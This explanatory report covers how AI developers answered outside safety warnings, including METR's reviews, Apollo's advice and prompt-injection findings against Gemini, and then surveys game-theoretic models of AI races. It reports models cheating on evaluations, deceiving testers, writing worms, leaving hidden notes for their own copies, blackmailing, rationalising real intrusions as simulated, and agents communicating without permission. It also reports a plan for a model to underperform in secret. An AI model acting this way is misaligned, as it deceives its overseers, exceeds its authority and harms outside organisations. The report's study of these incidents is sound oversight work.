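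The result was originally five out of 16, not none. Three people had answered that a replacement was likely within three months, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic went back to these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. But nobody asked the other eleven whether they had misread the question too, so the follow-up could only reduce the number of worrying answers.

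METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had argued only that the model could not fully automate research. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. METR was applying Anthropic's own description of the dangerous capability, which already included models that "dramatically accelerate" research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

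### What Anthropic changed

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two finished versions. The original review assessed the risk report as it then stood, and the updated review assessed it as METR expected it to read after corrections.

The two versions differ on two points. One of the five employees Anthropic contacted again never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no. METR thought the accurate summary was that fifteen people had put the chance below 50 percent and one had not answered. Anthropic had also asked staff about "modest" improvements to the supporting software but left that word out of the report, which made the result sound slightly stronger. METR expected Anthropic to correct both statements.

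The other seven objections, including the one about answer options and the one about acceleration without full automation, are in both versions. So the corrections METR expected would have improved the description of the survey but would not have changed the argument or the rating.

Anthropic later filled the gap in its argument. Under its July 2026 policy, a doubling in the pace of AI progress crosses the threshold, and in August it published a judgement about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR had recommended reporting more indicators of this kind, but Anthropic may have acted for its own reasons.

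Later evidence supports METR on this point. In February, Anthropic estimated with low confidence that progress had been "relatively steady over the last year or so". METR later found that Anthropic's scores had been rising much faster since October 2025. Anthropic's estimate covered only the first few months of that faster period, so it may have been reasonable at the time. But acceleration became a practical concern well before full automation, as METR had said it could. No evidence has yet contradicted the "very low" rating for Opus 4.6.

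### A review that accepted the conclusion

A few weeks earlier, METR had reviewed a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, for example by secretly undermining safety research. Anthropic put the risk of such sabotage leading to catastrophe at "very low but not negligible". In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed with this conclusion but was less satisfied with some of the claims supporting it.

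| Anthropic's claim | METR's view |
|---|---|
| Its training methods are relatively unlikely to give a model consistent, dangerous goals | Mostly agreed |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agreed |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain |
| Opus 4.6 is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm while monitored | Agreed, but found the argument weak |

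METR was uncertain about the third claim because a model may recognise that a scenario is artificial and behave well for that reason. METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. While measuring time horizons, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

METR shared its draft review with Anthropic on 25 February and received a revised report six days later, on 3 March. The draft review listed 8 significant and 15 minor open issues, and the revision settled 2 of the significant ones and 6 of the minor ones. Anthropic settled the two significant issues by acknowledging sources of bad goals other than reinforcement learning (training by reward) and by explaining more clearly which abilities sabotage would require. Most of the remaining significant issues called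 for new evidence that nobody could have produced in six days, such as experiments on how models behave when they know they are being tested.

Anthropic had cited the same staff survey in the sabotage report, and METR objected in February that "0 of 16" overstated the result. This minor issue would have been easy to fix, but the objection still applied to the revised report of 3 March, and the broader risk report still contained a nearly identical claim on 27 April.

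METR's suspicion that other misbehaviour had gone unnoticed now seems more plausible. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. A letter from the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) gives details from the company's reply to his questions. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic didn't discover it for about three months. In one case Claude Mythos 5 worked out that its planned action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that they were simulated.

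Anthropic's 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* names "motivated reasoning" as one cause of the incidents. METR had described something similar in March, noting that Opus 4.6 often rationalised incomplete solutions. The incidents suggest that this pattern deserved the further investigation METR had recommended, though they involved other models and so don't show that METR's doubts about Opus 4.6 were right.

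### Apollo's advice about Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4 "either internally or externally". In Apollo's tests, that version deceived people more often than any frontier model the group had studied. It sometimes tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo advised against deployment even though it thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

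Anthropic published the advice in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. The company explained that the early version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that further training had largely fixed this. Apollo's published assessment covered only the early version, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's own tests of the finished model.

It is unclear whether the warning was why Anthropic did not release the version Apollo had tested. Developers train many versions of a model, and Anthropic might never have released that one anyway. The released model, Claude Opus 4, still behaved badly in some artificial scenarios. In a study Anthropic published that June, it resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs of one such scenario, the same rate as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

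In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published that October, the outside reviewer METR agreed with Anthropic that the finished Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic (2025) had edited its report in response to METR and an internal review team. Apollo was probably right about the early version of the model, and Anthropic about the finished one.

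### Grok's image tools

In August 2025 xAI (now SpaceXAI) gave its Grok image and video generator a "spicy" mode that could produce sexual material. The Consumer Federation of America and other consumer groups asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate. They warned that the company was a small step away from a flood of sexual images of real people who had not consented.

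This was a specific warning about one product. The groups addressed it to regulators but made it public, and the company almost certainly saw the press coverage. It gave no substantive public answer. At the end of December, X, the social network that Grok is built into, made it easier to edit other people's photographs with Grok. Users began asking it to undress women and, in some cases, children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

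When Reuters asked about the images, xAI's automatic reply was "Legacy Media Lies". On 9 January 2026 the company limited image generation on X to paying users. After governments in several countries had opened investigations or blocked Grok, X announced on 14 January that it would stop users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The company could have done this in August, and rival image generators already had such restrictions.

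xAI's general safety rating has also fallen. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), it dropped from fourth to seventh place and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI received a specific warning about GPT-5.5 before releasing it. The UK's AI Security Institute spent six hours looking for weaknesses in the model's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. The warning reached the right people and led to changes, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's statement that those changes worked.

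Google has accepted one warning and rejected a similar one. In February 2025, security researchers told it that an attacker could hide instructions in a calendar invitation and make its Gemini assistant carry them out, including by operating lights and a boiler in someone's home. Google added defences before the researchers published their work that August. In September, the security company FireTail reported that Gemini also follows instructions written in characters that people can't see. Google declined to treat this as a security flaw because an attacker would still have to trick the user. That classification is defensible, though FireTail found that some rival assistants resisted the same attack.

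The best-documented warnings to Meta came from journalists. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with users registered as minors, and that employees had already raised similar concerns internally. Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured but restricted the chatbots somewhat. That August, Reuters obtained internal rules that allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

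All three companies, along with Anthropic, gave METR non-public information for a joint assessment in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* warned about "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without their developer's permission, and said these would probably become substantially harder to stop in the coming months. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to Casar's summary of OpenAI's report, OpenAI staff had noticed the agents communicating without permission in late May, but nobody had escalated the matter.

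### When disagreeing was reasonable

Some warnings have proved premature. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. Many outside researchers thought the company was exaggerating the danger. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and asked outside groups to study them. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and others found that people considered its articles fairly credible. OpenAI released the full model that November anyway, and reported it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

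The researchers were right about what GPT-2 could do, but few people seem to have misused it. By 2024 OpenAI was regularly catching propagandists who used its newer models, so the concern about misuse was several years early. OpenAI was right to release GPT-2 in the end, and releasing it in stages did the company little harm.

Reviewers also make mistakes because they lack information. In its first sabotage review, METR listed three objections that it dropped after Anthropic privately explained something. One was that Anthropic should report Opus 4.6's score on a test of rare, deliberate misbehaviour, since the company had said only that it had failed to get the model's best performance. METR withdrew this objection after Anthropic told it that the score was low.

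Outside criticism sometimes changes a developer's policy quickly. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* describes Anthropic's June 2026 plan to make Claude Fable 5 secretly perform worse for people using it to develop frontier AI. Anthropic dropped the plan within days of criticism from researchers, many of whom were also customers.

### The cases compared

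| Warning | How specific | Did it reach those who decide? | Did they answer? | What changed | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on automated research, 2026 | Very | Yes | Yes, privately | Two corrections expected; threshold widened later | Supports METR on acceleration and Anthropic on the rating |
| METR on sabotage by Opus 4.6, 2026 | Very | Yes | Yes, within a week | 8 of 23 open issues settled | Later models misbehaved unnoticed |
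| Apollo on early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Very | Yes | Yes, publicly | More training before release | METR found little sabotage risk in the released model |
| Consumer groups on Grok, 2025 | Fairly | Almost certainly | No substantive answer | Nothing until the scandal | Warning came true |
| UK AISI on GPT-5.5, 2026 | Very | Yes | Yes | Safeguards changed | AISI could not check the fix |
| Researchers on Gemini and calendars, 2025 | Very | Yes | Yes | Defences added | No clear test |
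| FireTail on Gemini and hidden text, 2025 | Very | Security team, at least | Yes, rejected | Nothing | No known serious harm |
| Journalists on Meta's chatbots, 2025 | Very | Yes | Disputed, then partly conceded | Rules rewritten | Internal document supported them |
| Researchers on GPT-2, 2019 | Fairly | Yes | Yes | Staged release continued | Little misuse of that model |
| Researchers on Fable 5, 2026 | Very | Yes | Yes | Plan dropped | Not applicable |

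Nearly all the warnings reached someone who could act on them, and most received an answer. The companies differed much more in what they changed and in whether outsiders could check those changes.

### What reviewers may publish

A published review puts pressure on a company because readers can see whether the company dealt with the objections. But the company usually decides whether a review happens and on what terms. METR wrote its two reviews of early 2026 under a confidentiality agreement that allowed Anthropic to veto publication. Anthropic had let METR tell people that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable, and it did not use one. Anthropic requested no cuts to the review of automated research. In the sabotage review, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

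Under OpenAI's terms in 2025, evaluators could publish whatever they found by independently testing a released model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). But they needed approval to publish results from before the release, when findings could still influence the decision to release the model.

Brundage and co-authors from many organisations (2026) argue that outsiders still cannot reliably check whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. The reviews described here support that view. Readers of METR's published objections to the February risk report could follow the argument but could not see most of the evidence behind it.

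METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research under an arrangement with Anthropic. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have forced a more independent check by using its power to order an external review.

The trust would have had good reason to ask about biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that Anthropic had changed its threshold for novel weapons. A model used to cross the threshold if it could "significantly help" dangerous people, but now it must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic acknowledged that its models may significantly help such people, but concluded that the models don't meet the new definition. A reviewer appointed by the trust could have examined whether the models had crossed the old threshold and whether the change was justified.

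### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By early December both companies had agreements with evaluators, but the terms were very different.

| Company and evaluator | Access or task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six staff with company computers, office space and internal tools | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture |
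| Anthropic, Accenture | Access comparable to an employee's, as announced | Anthropic pays for the work and has other business with Accenture |
| OpenAI, Apollo | Six people for four months; whether models could secretly work against their developers | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour during its largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a second study not yet settled |
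| OpenAI, Transluce | Six weeks; the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | May not publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has largely kept its promise in METR's case. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that, under terms announced on 15 October, METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can still demand redactions in a few categories agreed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

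METR has already used this access to produce a heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. An evaluator with ordinary access would not have seen the redacted evidence.

The arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company, is less convincing. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture would therefore not meet the standard that a group of evaluators argued for in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

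OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. The agreements cover useful projects with credible partners, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and may speak only to certain employees. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, including a study of internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower.

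The agreements do contain one helpful protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo's four months will last until at least March 2027, so nobody can yet judge how well this works.

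Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, employees who are unsure what they may say to an evaluator will probably say less.

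### Do the cases show systematic discounting?

xAI's handling of Grok is the clearest example of a company discounting a warning. The consumer groups described the danger accurately, rivals had already shown that a precaution was practical, and xAI gave no reason for going ahead. It is hard to argue that it weighed the evidence fairly and reached a different conclusion. But xAI is one company, and the other cases are more mixed.

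METR's reviews are the best evidence of what usually happens, because METR listed its objections before anyone knew how they would turn out, including those it later withdrew. Its two initial reviews in 2026 contained 32 open issues. Anthropic settled, or was expected to settle, 10 of them, including 3 of the 13 significant ones. It mostly corrected or clarified its wording and left requests for new evidence for later. This could mean that the company gave METR's harder criticisms too little weight, or equally that new experiments take longer than a few weeks, especially when the reviewer already agrees with the conclusion.

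A better test would be whether Anthropic made those improvements by its next report, in August. It did provide more evidence about acceleration.

The public record is a poor guide to how often companies act on outside warnings. If a tester privately reports a flaw and the company fixes it, usually nobody outside hears about it. Outsiders know about Apollo's advice only because Anthropic published it. A company that publishes its critics' findings will also appear to receive more criticism than one that keeps them secret, which is one reason Anthropic features so heavily here. Some warnings have no outcome to judge yet. GovAI's warning about clauses that tie a company's safeguards to its rivals' behaviour, for example, can't be tested until a company relies on one.

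The cases don't show that developers heed outsiders less than insiders, either. OpenAI failed to act on what its own staff saw in May 2026. It had made a similar mistake in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o because users liked it in trials, even though some of its expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered people excessively, and later called the release the wrong decision.

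Companies seem to respond fastest when ignoring a warning would immediately hurt them. Anthropic reversed its Fable 5 policy within days of an outcry from researchers. Meta changed its rules when Reuters was about to publish them, and X restricted Grok once governments intervened. Companies could act this way even if they judged the evidence correctly, because much of the harm from ignoring a warning falls on other people.

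Companies could make it easier to tell what they have done with warnings by disclosing which ones they received. In August, Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it that its models might break out of a test. By his account, the company did not fully answer.

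## Does knowing more about rivals make developers more careful?

Many of the mistakes described so far came from poor information, but better information about rivals can make developers either more or less careful. A developer that wrongly believes a competitor is close may take needless risks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. However, a company that learns its rival really is close behind may shorten its safety testing to stay in front. Researchers have built several mathematical models of technology races to work out when each effect is stronger.

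### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

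A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses its level of safety once, and Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can stay behind and let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to slightly less than s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. Overtaking is the better choice if

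s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, or up to 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1, without the follower overtaking it.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The follower could draw level by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because winning would then be worth 0.2 to it and the leader's success is worth the same (0.5 × 0.4). If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with safety of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind.

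| Lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

A leader takes full precautions only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity between the teams. This partly answers Zilan Qian's question about how large a lead over China would be enough, but nobody knows how to measure enmity between companies or countries, or how many months of progress equal 0.2 of a unit.

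Extra competitors make full information more dangerous, because they tend to narrow the gap between the best team and the second best. That gap averages a third of µ with two teams and a sixth of µ with five.

### Is ignorance safer?

Armstrong and colleagues compare full information with two other conditions, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where no team knows any capability, even its own. These are the chances of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. When µ is 1, having the highest possible capability instead of the lowest gives a team the same advantage as taking no precautions instead of full ones. When µ is 2, capability matters twice as much.

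| Enmity | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

If teams know only their own capability, the strong ones expect to win even if they are careful, while the weak ones take risks. A disaster is then likely only if every team is weak. If teams know everyone's capability, the danger comes from close races, which can happen however capable the teams are. As capability becomes more important, races between two weak teams become rare much faster than close races do. With µ at 10 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is about 1 percent if teams know only their own capability and almost 10 percent if they know everyone's.

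Armstrong and colleagues claim in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The top row of the table is an exception, since the teams there are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. They acknowledge this later in the paper, for cases where enmity is low and capability matters little.

Complete ignorance, where teams know neither their own progress nor their rivals', is never more dangerous than the other conditions. "Racing to the Precipice" described AI researchers in 2013 as close to that state, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Frontier developers now test their own models constantly, so the relevant question is whether they should also know about their rivals.

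### When the better team can still lose

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues changed this assumption and kept most of the rest. In their version, a team with score k₁ beats a rival with score k₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6 and 98 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the team with the higher score always wins.

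In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and safer knowing only their own when it is higher.

Cutting corners in a close race is worthwhile only if it greatly improves a team's chance of winning. If luck matters a lot, two teams that know they are level have little to gain from cutting corners, so both become more careful. A weak team that doesn't know how strong its rival is changes its behaviour much less.

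AI development hasn't been decisive so far, judging by how often the lead has changed hands between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that it may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. That would favour openness about capabilities. But if AI begins to automate AI research and small leads start to grow, the race will become more decisive, and telling two companies that they are almost level will become more dangerous.

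Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this change with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. American spending rose steeply, and a smaller share of it went to safety. The United States had also entered the war by then, so decisiveness is not the only possible explanation.

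The history of the atomic bomb fits poorly with the idea that a large lead makes people careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. The first test took place eight months after the Alsos mission captured papers showing that Germany had no bomb. By then the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan, and a momentum that none of these models include.

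A wide gap may restrain the follower more reliably. In the model in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

Both race models also start by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that teams take fewer precautions when the loser's safety matters too, because each team then gets less of the benefit of its own care. This version probably fits frontier developers better, since a company in third place can still lose control of an internal model.

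### When rivals can respond

Unlike the teams in these models, companies can watch one another and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. If the more capable company gets ahead of what these can handle, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

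A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β. If both companies race, their profits grow faster than if both keep pace with safety research, by (1 − g)(α − β). In the simplest version of the model, racing also exposes them to a constant risk λ per unit of time. They are therefore better off pacing themselves together if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

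In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5. A second threshold, (1 − g)α, is 1 in this example. If the risk is above this second threshold, a leader has reason to slow down for a while even if its rival never does. If the risk is between 0.5 and 1, either racing or restraint can last. Each company will race if it expects the other to race, and will hold back if it expects the other to hold back and to notice any cheating.

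Information about rivals is valuable in this middle range. Suppose a company's internal progress stays hidden for a time L. A company that cheats can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. Solving Fudenberg and Koh's equation for the same example, with their discount rate of 3, shows how long a delay the agreement can survive:

| Risk while racing (λ) | Longest delay at which pacing lasts |
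|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any |

The delays are in the model's own units of time and can't be read as months or years. In the model, companies that think the danger is small will race however much they know about each other. If they think it is very large, they can hold back even if they can't see each other's internal AI models. When the perceived danger is between these extremes, quicker detection can determine whether they race or hold back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay.

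Fudenberg and Koh view openness more favourably than Armstrong and colleagues because the companies in their model can respond to what they see before the race ends. Those companies also know exactly how dangerous the race is, whereas real developers disagree about this. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), finds that if companies doubt that their rivals are rational, every equilibrium may be one in which they race to ruin.

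### An experiment with paired volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in a race like this. The researchers recruited volunteers online and analysed the choices of 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company with one competitor.

Each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 points more, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the players split the prize if they were level. A winner who had chosen Unsafe then risked losing everything, and the risk rose with the share of rounds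 in which they had chosen it. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Races lasted nine rounds on average. If both players always chose Safe, each could expect about 59 points. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 points when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 when it was 60 percent and 7 when it was 90 percent. Choosing Unsafe was therefore quite sensible in the lowest-risk group, but in the other groups, two players who both kept choosing it could expect to do worse than if they had both stayed with Safe.

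Participants often chose Unsafe in all three groups. The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the most consistent was that people copied their rival. In the most detailed analysis, when the players were level and a player had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe in the next round by about 83 percent. An increase of that size would raise a probability of 50 percent to 65 percent.

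Being ahead or behind had a weaker effect, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. The effect also seemed to reverse when a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, with each step ahead raising the player's odds of choosing Unsafe again by about 19 percent. The data are better evidence that carelessness spreads than that falling behind causes it.

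The experiment can't show whether information about rivals helps, because every participant could see their rival's last move, progress, winnings and accumulated risk. To test this, the researchers would have had to hide some of that information from some pairs.

A two-player game also leaves out much of what companies face. A developer in third place out of five is both behind and ahead, and may respond more to the company catching up with it than to the leader. Players in the experiment risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI accident could harm the public and every other developer. The players also had no employees who might object, no regulators, and no reputation to protect after the race, which lasted about nine rounds. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two players, but its players are language models, which behaved more extremely than people do.

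### Capabilities and safeguards

The race models mostly concern what rivals know about one another's capabilities. Knowing about a rival's safeguards has a different effect. The earlier example of two teams, with the leader ahead by 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, can show this.

| What the teams do | Value to the leader | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| They race, and the leader wins with safety of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
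| Both take full precautions, and the leader wins | 1 | 0.5 |
| The leader takes full precautions, but the follower secretly cuts its safety to almost 0.8 and wins | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Both teams would prefer that they both take full precautions rather than race. But the follower would do even better by cheating, and a leader that expects this won't take full precautions. Telling the teams exactly how close they are doesn't help, because they already know that in every row.

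Now suppose an inspector can see both teams' safeguards and reports any cut in time for the other team to respond. If the follower cheats, the leader lowers its own safety and the race resumes, which leaves the follower with 0.2 instead of the 0.5 it gets by keeping to the agreement. The follower now has a reason to take precautions, so the leader can safely take them too. The gap between the teams hasn't changed, but both can take precautions because each can check that the other is doing so.

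The agreement fails if the inspector reports too late. It also fails if enmity is 1, because the leader's success is then worth nothing to the follower, with or without precautions.

Askell and colleagues describe responsible development as a collective action problem. They say cooperation is easier when companies trust one another, gain a lot from cooperating, lose a lot if everybody stops cooperating, lose little if a rival cheats, and gain little from their own cheating. Inspecting safeguards helps build trust, and detecting cheating quickly limits what the cheat can gain and what its victim can lose. News that a lead is narrow tends to make cheating more tempting.

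The experiment gives some indirect support to the case for inspections. If people copy a rival's carelessness, a developer that wrongly believes its rival is careless may lower its own standards. The GovAI researchers suspect that companies underrate one another's safeguards, which would make this mistake more likely.

An inspection may also confirm that a rival is careless, which could lead OpenAI and Anthropic to loosen their own commitments. An evaluator could reduce this danger by giving a company a fixed period to repair a weakness before telling its rivals, as security researchers often do with software flaws. This would work for a problem like a faulty filter, but not if the company didn't intend to fix it.

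### What developers could usefully share

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways in which frontier developers could work together. They would reveal different amounts about who is ahead:

| Form of cooperation | What rivals would learn about safeguards | What rivals would learn about capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one another's models | How and when they fail | A lot, if the tests include internal models |
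| Reporting incidents and near misses | Which protections failed | Usually little, unless a model did something new |
| Exchanging safety methods | What other companies use | Little |
| Pausing at an agreed danger threshold | Whether a company keeps its promise | That a company has reached the threshold |

If the argument above is right, developers should start by sharing incident reports and safety methods, which help everyone and reveal little about a developer's lead. Sharing these is also the easiest to defend under competition law, though Felstead recommends new legal protection for safety cooperation in general. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share some information with one another, but they have published few details of how this works.

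Information about safeguards can't be fully separated from information about capabilities. A filter that is adequate for a weak model may be useless for a strong one, so an inspector has to know how capable the model is. A company that suddenly strengthens its protections against biological weapons also gives its rivals a hint about what its latest model can do.

An outside evaluator could deal with much of this if it had full access to the companies' internal information but published very little of it. It could say whether each company's safeguards were adequate for its most capable internal model without saying how capable that model was. If the companies had agreed on a maximum pace, the evaluator could report whether any of them had exceeded it without ranking them. METR did almost the opposite when it published its finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Rivals learned about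 Anthropic's speed but not whether its safeguards had kept up.

No evaluator could yet do this for the whole industry, since even METR has broad access only at Anthropic.

Some agreements would need more openness about capabilities. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether such a pact can hold depends on how far ahead the leader is, so both sides would need a reasonable idea of the gap.

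A leading developer might prefer to decide case by case whether to disclose its lead, announcing a wide one to discourage rivals and keeping quiet about a narrow one. Rivals would soon work out that silence meant a narrow lead. An evaluator can avoid this by deciding in advance what to publish and publishing it whatever the result.
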